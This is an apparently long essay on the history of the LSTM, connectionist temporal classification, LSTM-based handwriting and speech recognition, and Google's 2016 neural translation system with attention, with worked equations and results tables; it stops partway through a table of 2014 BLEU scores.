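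The Toronto group had some reason to play down data, since dropout was partly their invention, so the credit they gave to Li's group deserves some weight. Malik, a former sceptic, also put large datasets and computing power ahead of the technical innovations, and by 2017 he thought dropout was no longer so crucial because newer methods could do its job. But the Toronto group's own experiments show that ImageNet and a fast graphics card were not enough in July 2012, because their network could not beat the older methods without dropout. Dropout needs no special hardware and takes only a few lines of code, so someone could have tried it much earlier, but it would have helped much less before researchers had networks large enough to overfit a million photographs.

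## The LSTM of 1997 and the changes made to it

LeCun's first convolutional networks read real mail in 1989. The recurrent networks of that time had a more basic fault, since they could hardly be trained to remember anything for more than about ten steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to fix this. Members of Schmidhuber's laboratory then changed it several times before Google deployed it.

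### Vanishing gradients

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a network that has read 100 items behaves like one with 100 layers. The error signal can therefore fade over steps as it does over layers, because backpropagation multiplies it by a weight and a slope each time. If a single unit feeds back into itself and the slope stays the same, then:

error signal q steps back = error signal now × (slope × weight)^q

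If the slope times the weight is 0.9 at each step, the error signal shrinks over 100 steps to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from the start of the sequence. If the product is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and the weights swing wildly.

With the sigmoid, the error signal usually vanishes. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the weight must be at least 4 to bring the factor up to 1. Larger weights don't reliably help, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve. Suppose a unit's only input is a constant 0.5. A weight of 8 gives a sum of 4, where the slope is about 0.018, so the factor is only 0.14. No weight brings the factor above 0.45 in this case, and at 0.45 per step the error signal falls to about 1/3,000 of its original size in ten steps.

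Hochreiter worked out this analysis in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, which he wrote in German. Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues independently published essentially the same analysis in 1994.

### The memory cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started from the fact that the error signal stays constant only when the slope of a unit's activation function times the weight of its connection to itself equals 1. The simplest way to meet this condition is to use the activation function f(x) = x, whose slope is 1, and fix the weight at 1. The unit then keeps its value from step to step, and the error signal passes back unchanged over any number of steps. They called this the constant error carousel.

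The carousel works badly on its own because other units feed into it and read from it. A weight that lets in one important input also lets in the irrelevant inputs that follow, so training pushes the weight both up and down. Training also pushes the outgoing weights in both directions, because the stored value should reach the rest of the network at some moments and not at others. The LSTM therefore has one gate on the carousel's input and another on its output. Each gate is a unit that multiplies the signal passing through it by a value between 0 and 1.

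At each step t, the 1997 cell computes:

input gate: i(t) = σ(weighted sum for the input gate)

output gate: o(t) = σ(weighted sum for the output gate)

stored value: s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) × g(weighted sum for the cell)

output: y(t) = o(t) × h(s(t))

Here σ is the sigmoid, and g and h are sigmoids rescaled to range from −2 to 2 and from −1 to 1, respectively. Each weighted sum has its own weights and combines the current input with the previous outputs of the cells and gates.

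Suppose the input gate is 1 at the first step and g gives 0.8, so the cell stores 0.8. If the gate then stays at 0, later inputs don't change the stored value. When the output gate opens at step 100, the cell outputs h(0.8), or about 0.38. But a sigmoid gate never quite reaches 0. If the input gate stayed at 0.01 and g kept giving 0.8, the stored value would roughly double over 100 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reduced this drift by giving the input gates negative starting biases, which kept them nearly closed early in training.

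They also simplified training by sending errors back through time only inside the cells. An error that reached a cell's inputs or gates changed the weights there and went no further. This truncated gradient kept the error signal in the carousel constant, and its memory use did not grow with the length of the sequence. In a few tests the full gradient did no better. The truncated version could not easily learn to compare two widely separated inputs when neither was useful alone, for example to report whether they differed.

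### The artificial tasks

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM on six groups of tasks, all with sequences that a program generated.

| Task | Shortest time lag, in steps | Weights | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar | 9 | 264 to 276 | 8,440 to 39,740 |
| Recall the first symbol after a fixed series of others | 100 | 10,504 | 5,040 |
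| Recall an early symbol after random distracting ones | About 50 to 1,000 | 364 to 6,064 | 30,000 to 203,000 |
| Classify a noisy sequence by its first one or three numbers | 100 to 1,000 | 102 | 27,380 to 565,640 |
| Add two marked numbers | 50 to 500 | 93 | 74,000 to 853,000 |
| Multiply two marked numbers | 50 | 93 | 482,000 to 1,273,000 |
| Report the order of two or three marked symbols | 24 to 40 | 156 to 308 | 31,390 to 571,100 |

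Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried ordinary recurrent networks on the second task in the table. With a lag of 4 steps, the best setting succeeded in 78% of runs. With a lag of 10, every run failed, even after five million sequences. At a lag of 100, a method that Schmidhuber had published in 1992 succeeded in a third of runs, and the LSTM succeeded in all 18.

In the adding task, each step supplied a random number between −1 and 1 and a marker. The network had to output the sum of the two marked numbers at the end of the sequence. With a lag of at least 500 steps, a network with 93 weights got about one of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

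The largest of these networks had about as many weights as the 1989 zip code reader, but even small networks took a lot of computation to train on long sequences. The longest distractor task used a network with 6,064 weights and 49,000 training sequences of about 1,000 steps each, so the forward passes alone took some 300 billion multiplications. The forward passes for training LeNet-5 took about 480 billion.

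Hochreiter and Schmidhuber planned to test the LSTM next on real data, such as time series, music and speech, to find its practical limits. The convolutional network of 1989 already worked on a real task, so the two gaps start at different stages of development.

### Random guessing beats the published methods

In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, a companion paper for the 1996 NIPS conference, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber checked how hard the usual long-time-lag benchmarks were. Their program set every weight to a random number between −100 and 100, tested the network on 100 sequences without any training, and tried again until one network classified them all correctly.

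One popular benchmark was the 2-sequence problem, in which a sequence begins with 1 or −1 and continues with noise, and the network has to report at the end which number came first. The best of six methods that Bengio's group had tested in 1994 needed 6,400 sequences and still had a 6% error. Guessing the network's weights at random solved the problem after 718 tries on average, or 22 with a network of three parameters.

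In the parity problem, the network has to report whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Simulated annealing, a search method, had needed about 810,000 trials on sequences of 25 to 50 steps. Guessing the weights at random took about 2,800 trials on sequences of 500 to 600 steps, and 250 with a network that had fewer connections. On the simplest of the Tomita grammars, another standard benchmark, guessing took 182 trials, while the published method needed at least 23,000 sequences.

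These counts are not strictly comparable, because one guess can require testing a network on up to 100 sequences, although a bad network usually fails on the first few. Bengio also told them that guessing might do worse with other input formats or other kinds of noise. But the margins are large enough to show that several of these tasks were too easy to demonstrate progress.

The LSTM was also slower than guessing on the 2-sequence problem, and the truncated LSTM could not solve the 500-step parity problem, which guessing could. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged both results and responded by designing tasks, such as the adding problem, that guessing could not solve in reasonable time.

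This probably made it harder to persuade researchers to use the LSTM. Those who worked on digits could compare every method on MNIST, but random search could solve the benchmarks for long sequences, and the best evidence for the LSTM came from tasks its inventors had designed.

### Forget gates and peepholes

The 1997 cell could add to its stored value but had no gate for clearing it. This did no harm in the experiments because the program reset the network after every sequence. In a continuous stream, such as speech, the boundaries between sequences are not marked. The stored value can then keep growing until the output function h flattens out and the gradient vanishes again.

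Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, tested the LSTM on continual versions of the standard tasks. The original LSTM and all the other methods failed. The group then added a forget gate, a third gate that multiplies the old stored value:

s(t) = f(t) × s(t−1) + i(t) × g(weighted sum for the cell)

When f(t) is near 0, the cell clears itself. With this gate, the LSTM solved the continual tasks easily.

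The forget gate removed the original carousel's guarantee that the error signal would stay constant, because the signal is now multiplied by the gate's value, f(t), at each step. If the gate stays at 0.9, only 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, as in an ordinary recurrent network. If it stays at 0.999, about 90% is left. Training can therefore adjust how long the network remembers to suit the task.

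Another weakness was timing. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote that the LSTM could not reliably distinguish a signal 99 steps earlier from one 100 steps earlier. One reason is that the gates received the stored value only through the cell's output, which is close to zero whenever the output gate is closed. *Recurrent nets that time and count* (Gers and Schmidhuber, 2000) added peephole connections, which run directly from the stored value to the gates. *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber, 2002) reported that an LSTM with peepholes learned to distinguish spikes 49 steps apart from spikes 50 steps apart, without any shorter examples to learn from first.

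### The full gradient, two directions and several layers

In 2005 Alex Graves and Schmidhuber replaced the truncated gradient with the full one, which sends the error back through every connection, not only through the cells. A programmer can check a full gradient by changing one weight slightly and measuring how the error responds, which makes programming mistakes easier to find. The truncated gradient is an approximation, so it fails this check even when the program is correct. The full gradient uses more memory because the program has to store the activity of the whole sequence.

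The same work introduced the bidirectional LSTM. An ordinary LSTM bases each output only on the input so far, but the best interpretation of a sound or a pen stroke often depends on what comes after it. The bidirectional version has two hidden layers, one processing the sequence forwards and the other backwards, and the output layer combines them. The backward layer can't start until the sequence has ended, which makes the design awkward for live use.

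The networks of 1997 had one hidden layer. Later researchers stacked several, so that each layer's outputs became the next layer's input sequence. In a stacked network, the truncated gradient would have stopped errors at a cell's inputs, so a lower layer would have received no training signal through the cells above it. Stacked LSTMs became common in speech recognition from about 2013.

In 2014, Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues published a simpler cell, the gated recurrent unit, which merges the input and forget gates into one and leaves out the peepholes.

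### Which parts matter

By 2015 the standard LSTM combined several changes that researchers had tested on small problems, but nobody had systematically measured what each one contributed. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, compared the standard design with eight variants, each of which differed from it in one respect. They worked in Schmidhuber's institute, so they had some stake in the design.

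They used three tasks with real data. In speech, the network labelled each short slice of a recording with one of 61 sounds. In handwriting, it turned pen movements into characters. In music, it predicted the next notes of chorales by Bach. For each variant on each task, they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight change) and the number of cells. The 5,400 runs took an average of 24 hours each on one processor, or nearly 15 years of computing in total. The table compares the best 10% of runs for each variant with the best 10% for the standard LSTM, and lists a variant as worse only if the difference is statistically significant.

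| Change to the standard LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No activation function on the cell's output | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No input gate | Worse | Worse | No clear change |
| No output gate | Worse | Worse | No clear change |
| No activation function on the cell's input | Worse | Worse | No clear change |
| Input and forget gates merged | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
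| No peepholes | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gates also receive all gates' previous outputs, as in 1997 | No clear change | No clear change | Worse |

No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM. The forget gate and the output activation function (h in the equations above) mattered most, although the peephole work of 2000 had dropped h for lack of evidence that it was needed. Greff and colleagues suggested that h stops a large stored value from destabilising the rest of the network. Peepholes, which had been essential for telling 49 steps from 50, made no clear difference on these tasks.

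The music results deserve less weight than the others because the training set had only 229 pieces and the group's best score was much worse than the best published one.

van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, went further and kept only the forget gate. Their simplified LSTM beat the standard one on several benchmarks. The 1997 LSTM had an input gate and an output gate, so the one gate it lacked is the one that seems able to do most of the work alone.

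Neither study tested the 1997 LSTM itself. It had no forget gate or peepholes, had extra connections between its gates, and was trained with a truncated gradient. Greff and colleagues changed one feature at a time and trained every variant with the full gradient. Their results suggest that the original would have done worse on speech and handwriting than the 2005 version, but don't show by how much.

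The study also found that the learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in results between runs. A researcher who tried a few settings on a slow computer could easily have mistaken a good design for a bad one. Schmidhuber said in a talk for Serious Science that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, a study like Greff's would have cost about 4,000 times as much in 1997.

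### When the LSTM was invented

The length of the LSTM's gap depends mainly on which version counts as the start.

| Start | What existed by then | Years to Google's translation service of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Hochreiter's thesis, with the vanishing gradient analysis | 25 |
| 1995 | First technical report on the LSTM | 21 |
| 1997 | Journal paper | 19 |
| 2000 | Forget gate and peepholes | 16 |
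| 2005 | Full gradient and bidirectional version | 11 |

Schmidhuber traces the LSTM's origins to June 1991, and said in the Serious Science talk that Hochreiter's thesis already contained the first idea. But the 1997 paper cites the thesis for experiments with an ungated carousel, which worked only on certain simple problems. The thesis therefore explained the problem and contained part of the solution. Greff and colleagues date the LSTM to 1995, when the first technical report appeared. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's revised report of December 1996 has the same cell equations as the journal paper, so 1997 is slightly late for the original design.

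The LSTM's gap could also be counted from 2000 or 2005, because the LSTMs that spread had forget gates and used the full gradient. By the same reasoning, the count for convolutional networks starts in 1989, because Fukushima's earlier network lacked the backpropagation that later ones used. The argument is weaker for the LSTM because the 1997 version could already be trained to give answers its designers chose, and every revision has kept its central idea of a stored value that changes by addition.

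Finishing the design therefore took three to eight of the nineteen years after 1997. Slow computers were probably not the main reason for that part of the delay. A forget gate adds only about a third more weights, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already tried the full gradient before 1997. They saw no benefit, which they attributed to the error signal vanishing quickly outside the cells. Resetting the network after each sequence had also hidden the need for a forget gate. Few people were working on the problem, and Schmidhuber's laboratory produced every change up to 2005. The main parts of the design then existed for at least eleven years before a service on Google's scale used them for translation.

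## LSTMs in handwriting and speech recognition, 2005 to 2015

By 2005 the LSTM had a forget gate, could be trained with the full gradient, and had a version that processed sequences in both directions. Researchers still could not train one directly on ordinary recordings and their transcripts, because training a recurrent network required a correct label at every time step and a transcript does not give the timing of the words.

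### Labels without timing

Speech recognisers cut sound into slices of about 10 milliseconds. A word that lasts half a second becomes about 50 slices, but its transcript lists only a few sounds. When Sak and colleagues announced Google's 2015 voice search models, they gave the example of "museum", in which it is hard to tell where the "y" sound after the "m" ends and the "oo" sound begins. The exact moment makes no difference to the transcript.

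Joined-up handwriting makes the problem circular. A program needs to separate the letters before it can recognise them, but it often can't separate them without recognising the word first. This is known as Sayre's paradox.

People marked the boundaries between sounds by hand for TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences that became a standard test. But this takes a lot of work, and the marks are partly arbitrary because one sound runs into the next.

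### The established rival

LSTMs had to outperform hidden Markov models (HMMs), which could already handle recordings in which the boundaries between sounds were not marked. An HMM describes speech as a series of states, typically three for each sound, that the recognizer cannot observe directly. A separate component estimates how well each slice of the recording fits each state. For about 30 years this component was a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves fitted to training recordings. Using these estimates, the recognizer searches for the series of states that best fits the whole recording, which identifies the sounds and their boundaries together. A pronunciation dictionary turns the sounds into words, and a language model scores how plausible each sequence of words is.

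Hidden Markov models (HMMs) assume that each slice of audio depends only on the current state, so they represent the influence of earlier sounds badly. A recurrent network can keep information about those sounds in its memory. In the 1990s researchers built hybrid systems in which an HMM assigned a state to every slice and a recurrent network learned to predict those assignments. A hybrid still needed a complete HMM system, and any alignment mistakes the HMM made became errors in the network's training data.

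### Connectionist temporal classification

In *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006), Graves, Fernández and colleagues found a way to train a recurrent network using only recordings and their transcripts. They worked mainly in Schmidhuber's laboratory. Their method is usually called CTC.

CTC gives the network one extra output, the blank, which means "no label here". At every slice, a softmax divides the probability among the letters and the blank. Choosing one symbol per slice produces a path. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so CCAT and CA–T (where – is the blank) both become CAT. Double letters need a blank between them, or the two t's in "letter" would merge into one.

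Suppose a recording of the word "cat" has four slices, and a half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Blank | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The probability of a path is the product of its four numbers. Seven paths collapse to CAT:

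| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.0216 |
| CAAT | 0.0540 |
| CATT | 0.0360 |
| –CAT | 0.0072 |
| C–AT | 0.0216 |
| CA–T | 0.0720 |
| CAT– | 0.0120 |
| Total | 0.2244 |

The network therefore gives the correct transcript a probability of about 22%. Training makes the correct transcript more probable by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.5.

Backpropagation then moves each output towards its share of the valid paths' total probability. Four of the seven paths have an A in slice 2, and together they account for 0.174 of the 0.2244, or 78%. The network gave A a probability of only 50% there, so training raises it. No valid path has a T in slice 2, so training lowers that output towards zero. The training data doesn't specify when the A occurs. A trained CTC network usually produces a short spike for each label, with blanks in between.

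Over 100 slices, about 1.4 billion paths spell CAT, too many to list in practice. CTC instead keeps a running total for each of seven positions in the word: blank, C, blank, A, blank, T, blank. Each total depends on at most three totals from the previous slice, so CTC computes only 700 totals.

HMM researchers had long used an algorithm similar to CTC's, and the softmax output layer dated from 1990. CTC could therefore have been developed well before 2006 on the hardware available at the time, so this part of the LSTM's delay seems to have happened because no one had thought of the method yet.

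Graves and colleagues tested CTC on TIMIT, which has 4,620 training sentences and 61 kinds of sound. Their bidirectional LSTM had 114,662 weights and an error rate of 30.5%, counting wrong, inserted and omitted sounds. The better of two HMMs had more than 900,000 parameters and an error rate of 35.2%, but it used no information about which sounds tend to follow which, so it was not the strongest possible baseline. A hybrid of an HMM and the same LSTM had an error rate of 31.6%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the LSTM, while CTC made the system simpler.

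### Handwriting

The LSTM's advantage was clearer in handwriting recognition. *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition* (2009), by Graves, Liwicki and colleagues, compared an LSTM with an HMM on whole lines of handwritten English, some recorded from a pen on a whiteboard and some scanned from paper. Both systems used the same prepared data, 20,000-word dictionary and language model.

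| Data | Training lines | LSTM weights | LSTM words correct | HMM words correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard | 5,364 | 117,681 | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Scanned paper | 6,161 | 105,082 | 74.1% | 64.5% |

Microsoft's commercial recogniser for tablet computers scored 71.3% on the whiteboard test. It was trained on different data and used a more sophisticated language model, so the comparison is loose, but a network with about 100,000 weights was at least competitive with it.

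Scanned images are harder for a recurrent network because they have two dimensions. Graves and Schmidhuber, in *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2008), connected each memory cell along both dimensions and scanned the image from all four corners. Further layers reduced the result to a single row, which CTC could label. They trained the network on 30,000 images of handwritten Tunisian town names. They had missed the deadline for a 2007 contest on this task, but the organisers scored their system on the secret test images. It identified the correct town for 91.4% of them, compared with 87.2% for the contest winner.

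Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber did not know Arabic. At first they forgot that it reads from right to left and trained their handwriting recognition network on reversed transcripts. It still got only 17.8% of characters wrong, compared with 10.7% when trained with the correct order. Most of the other competition entries used hidden Markov models, whose input features engineers had to redesign for each alphabet.

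Schmidhuber's 2014 survey credits LSTMs trained with CTC with winning three handwriting contests in 2009, in Arabic, Farsi and French. HMMs remained in use after these wins. Doetsch (2013), in *RWTH AHR System*, listed both HMMs and LSTMs as the best systems in the Arabic contests held between 2005 and 2011.

### A stronger rival in speech

In speech recognition, the existing systems improved before LSTMs could replace them. Around 2012, companies began to swap the Gaussian mixtures in these systems for deep feedforward networks, which have no memory and see a fixed window of perhaps 11 to 21 slices of audio. They had to change only this component and could keep the HMM, the dictionary and the language model.

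LSTMs trained with CTC were much harder to add to existing speech recognisers. Graves, Jaitly and Mohamed (2013), in *Hybrid Speech Recognition with Deep Bidirectional LSTM*, wrote that such methods could not easily be used in existing large-vocabulary systems, and that combining them with word-level language models was particularly awkward. Graves had done this for handwriting with a 20,000-word vocabulary, but the language model Google used for voice search in 2014 had a vocabulary of 2.6 million words. Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues (2014), in *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs*, showed that a recogniser could work without the HMM's "cumbersome infrastructure", but by then companies had built it.

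LSTMs first caught up with other speech recognition methods on the TIMIT benchmark. In *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) acknowledged that recurrent networks had so far given disappointing results in speech. They stacked several bidirectional LSTM layers and reached 18.4% error with CTC alone. Adding a second network that predicted each sound from the sounds before it lowered the error to 17.7%, in a model with 4.3 million weights.

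Much of the apparent fall in the error rate, from 30.5% in 2006 to 17.7% in 2013, may come from easier scoring. By 2013 researchers were merging the 61 sounds into 39 groups before counting errors, and testing on a smaller core set of speakers. The 17.7% also came from a single run. When Graves, Jaitly and Mohamed repeated the experiment four times, the average was 18.1%.

Their repeat experiments also showed that CTC depended on the LSTM's memory, but that an LSTM could do just as well on TIMIT in the older HMM-based system. With CTC, a deep network of ordinary recurrent units had 37.6% error, about twice the LSTM's. When an HMM supplied the alignments instead, the ordinary network's error fell to 21.9%, while a comparable LSTM had 19.3%. Adding random noise to the weights during training, to reduce overfitting, then cut the LSTM's error to 18.0%.

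The result on a larger vocabulary was less impressive. On 14 hours of sentences from the Wall Street Journal, an LSTM with 29.9 million weights got 11.7% of words wrong, against 12.3% for a feedforward network. Yet the LSTM mislabelled far fewer slices of audio, 30.0% against 44.6%. Graves, Jaitly and Mohamed suspected that it had learned word patterns that interfered with the language model. They also had not given the feedforward network the usual pre-training, and doing so might have erased the difference.

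A good language model can hide differences between acoustic models by correcting their mistakes. Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka (2018), in *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task*, therefore preferred TIMIT, where the task is to recognise single sounds and the results are much more sensitive to the acoustic model. For a company, however, the number of wrong words matters most, and in 2013 an LSTM reduced it only slightly.

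### Large-vocabulary LSTMs at Google

Google's researchers used the hybrid approach. Sak, Senior and Beaufays wrote in *Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2014) that they believed they were the first to apply LSTMs to large-vocabulary speech recognition. In November 2013 they had submitted the work to a conference, which rejected it because the text ran onto a page reserved for references. Beaufays's co-authorship is further evidence against the May 2012 launch date in her blog post.

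The researchers had about 1,900 hours of voice searches and dictation, made up of some 3 million utterances transcribed by hand. The TIMIT speech corpus has hundreds of times fewer utterances.

Sak, Senior and Beaufays, in *Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Large Scale Acoustic Modeling*, published later in 2014, found that a standard LSTM with one layer got 12.4% of words wrong, compared with 11.3% for Google's best feedforward network. They stacked two layers and added a projection, a small layer that compresses the cells' 800 outputs to 512 numbers. The final layer had about 14,000 units, one for each HMM state, so the compression cut its weights from 11.4 million to 7.3 million. The new network got 10.5% of words wrong with 13 million weights, compared with the feedforward network's 85 million.

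The LSTM made 7% fewer errors than the feedforward network and was less than a sixth of its size. After 48 hours of training, it already outperformed the feedforward network, which took a few weeks to train.

### Training without graphics cards

None of these LSTM projects reported using a GPU, although several did not name their hardware.

| Work | Training data | Weights | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
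| Graves and colleagues, 2006 | 4,620 spoken sentences | 115,000 | Not stated |
| Graves and Schmidhuber, 2008 | 30,000 images of Arabic handwriting | 159,000 | Desktop computer, about 85 hours |
| Graves and colleagues, 2013 | TIMIT sentences | 4.3 million | Not stated |
| Graves and colleagues, 2013 | 14 hours of read news | 29.9 million | Not stated |
| Sak and colleagues, February 2014 | 1,900 hours of voice queries | Various | One multi-core machine |
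| Sak and colleagues, later in 2014 | 1,900 hours of voice queries | 13 million | Cluster of ordinary processors, 200 hours |

The Toronto group may have used GPUs in 2013, since the same laboratory had trained AlexNet on them. Google's researchers chose CPUs because the programs were simpler to write and debug and they could spread the work over many machines. In the February 2014 comparison, they trained the feedforward networks on a GPU and the LSTMs on a CPU.

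An LSTM also allows less parallel computation than a convolution, because it must finish each time step before starting the next. A chip can work in parallel only within a step or across several recordings. Google's program handled four recordings at once in each thread.

LSTM handwriting and speech recognition depended much less on GPUs than image recognition did, but still needed faster computers. If computing became ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber says, the 85-hour Arabic run would have taken about a year and a half on a similarly priced machine in 1997. Google's cluster had as many as 500 machines. If the 13-million-weight network used all of them for 200 hours, training took about 11 machine-years.

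### Google's services of 2015

Google adopted CTC later than the LSTM, and only after several fixes. In *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) reported that some CTC training runs never converged, probably because so many alignments counted as correct. They fed the network eight slices of audio at a time and moved forward three, so it ran every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10. This left fewer possible alignments and greatly reduced the computation.

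They then compared one-directional networks, the kind that can transcribe live speech, on deliberately noisy voice searches. An LSTM trained on HMM alignments got 14.0% of words wrong. Training with CTC gave a similar 14.2% when the labels were plain sounds. CTC did better, at 12.9%, only with context-dependent sounds, which treat an "a" between "c" and "t" as different from an "a" elsewhere. HMM engineers had used such labels for years. All three networks also had a final round of training aimed at reducing word errors, a technique already used on older speech systems. The maturity of HMM systems had delayed the switch, but techniques developed for those systems also improved the LSTM once researchers transferred them.

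The CTC network had learned to delay its output by about 300 milliseconds, because processing more of the sentence made the output more accurate. To reduce this delay before launch, the team trained the network to produce output closer to the true timing. Google announced the launch in September 2015.

A month earlier, Beaufays had described a rebuilt system for transcribing voicemail. The old one had used Gaussian mixtures since 2009. Users donated messages after being assured that nobody would listen to them, so the team had no human transcripts for most of the data. It used the recogniser to transcribe the messages, retrained the models on those transcripts and repeated the process. The error rate fell by about half. But the old system was already well out of date, and the team had also retrained its language model, so only part of the improvement came from the LSTM.

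In both services the LSTM took over modelling sounds, while other parts of the recogniser stayed in place. Google's voice search applications still used separately trained acoustic, pronunciation and language models in December 2017, according to Sainath and Wu's *Improving End-to-End Models For Speech Recognition* (2017).

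## Google's neural translation system of 2016

In translation, unlike in speech recognition, Google replaced the whole system.

Google Translate had used phrase-based translation since its launch in 2006. The program split a sentence into short runs of words, looked up possible translations of each run in a huge table compiled from bilingual texts, and searched for the combination with the best total score, part of which came from a language model. Because the program translated the pieces largely independently, they often fitted together badly. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a New York Times Magazine article about the project, compares the old and new systems' translations of a Spanish sentence by Borges. The old system's began "One is not what is for what he writes", and the new one's began "You are not what you write".

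### Encoder and decoder

A translation program has to turn one sequence into another that may have a different length and word order. For example, "the black cat" becomes "le chat noir" in French, with the noun before the adjective. CTC could not handle this reordering, because it assumes the labels come in the same order as the sounds.

In June 2014 Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, published a design with two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in "the", "black" and "cat" one at a time and updates its internal state after each. Its final state is a list of numbers that represents the whole phrase. The decoder starts from that list and gives every word in its French vocabulary a probability. If "le" comes out highest, the program writes "le" and feeds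 it back into the decoder, which computes probabilities for the next word. This continues until the most probable output is a marker for the end of the sentence. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

P(le chat noir) = P(le) × P(chat, after le) × P(noir, after le chat) × P(end, after le chat noir)

Each factor also depends on the encoder's list. Training adjusts both networks together to raise this product for human translations, so nobody has to mark which words correspond.

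Cho's group used their network only to score phrase pairs for a phrase-based translation system. They built it from gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and got no meaningful results from ordinary units without gates.

Three months later Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used LSTMs to translate whole sentences directly. Their encoder and decoder each had four layers of 1,000 cells, and the encoder passed the decoder a list of 8,000 numbers. Their most effective change was to feed in the English words in reverse order, so that "the" came right before "le". This gave training some short connections to start from, and it raised the score of a single network from 26.2 to 30.6 on the BLEU scale, explained below. The LSTM had bridged gaps of 1,000 steps in the artificial tests of 1997, but on real sentences of 20 or 30 words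 it still learned much better when some of the gaps were short.

### The bottleneck and attention

The encoder's list has the same length for every sentence. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 333 per word for a three-word phrase, but only 20 per word for a 50-word sentence. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) found that translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. In one test sentence, a doctor could admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". A network without attention translated the beginning correctly, but ended with a French phrase that means "based on his state of health".

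That example comes from Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which used attention to remove the bottleneck. Their program keeps the encoder's output for every word instead of only the final state. The encoder runs in both directions and produces 2,000 numbers per word, so the decoder can draw on 100,000 numbers for a 50-word sentence.

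Before each French word, a small extra network compares the decoder's current state with the stored output for each English word and gives it a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(score of word j) / sum of exp(score) over all words

context = weight₁ × output₁ + weight₂ × output₂ + …

The decoder uses this context to choose its next word. Suppose that before "noir" the scores for "the", "black" and "cat" are 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 11.1, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. With similar invented scores for the other words, the whole translation might look like this:

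| French word | Weight on "the" | Weight on "black" | Weight on "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| le | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| chat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| noir | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The weights on "cat" are useful even when the program is writing another word, because "chat" is masculine and so requires the article "le" and the adjective "noir" instead of "noire". Bahdanau and colleagues saw the same effect in their trained network, which needed both words of "the man" to produce the "l'" of "l'homme". The network also handled changes in word order, as in "European Economic Area", whose words are reversed in French.

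Attention also makes training easier. Smerity explains in *Peeking into the neural network architecture used for Google's Neural Machine Translation* that it gives the error signal a shortcut from the decoder to any input word, so the signal does not have to pass through every step between them. But attention requires more calculation, because the program scores every input word for every output word. If both sentences have 50 words, it computes 2,500 scores.

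### The results of 2014

Researchers usually measure translation quality with BLEU, which compares a program's output with a human translation. BLEU calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of those four shares, multiplied by 100, with a penalty for output that is too short.

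Suppose the human wrote "the black cat sat on the mat" and the program wrote "the black cat sat on a mat". The program matches 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 pairs, 3 of 5 triples and 2 of 4 longer runs:

BLEU = 100 × (6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4) ≈ 64

One nearly harmless change lowers the BLEU score by 36 points, so a good translation in different words can score badly. BLEU is more useful for comparing systems on the same few thousand sentences, though the score still depends on how it is calculated. Sutskever and colleagues calculated a score of 37.0 for the best phrase-based system of 2014, while the contest's website listed 35.8.

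The scores in the table are all for the same 3,003 sentences, translated from English into French. The neural networks all learned from roughly the same text, about 12 million sentence pairs with 348 million French words.

| System | Hardware and training time | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard phrase-based system | Not applicable | 33.3 |
| Cho and colleagues, scoring phrases for that system | About 3 days | 33.9 |
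| Bahdanau and colleagues, without attention | One GPU, 108 hours | 17.8 |
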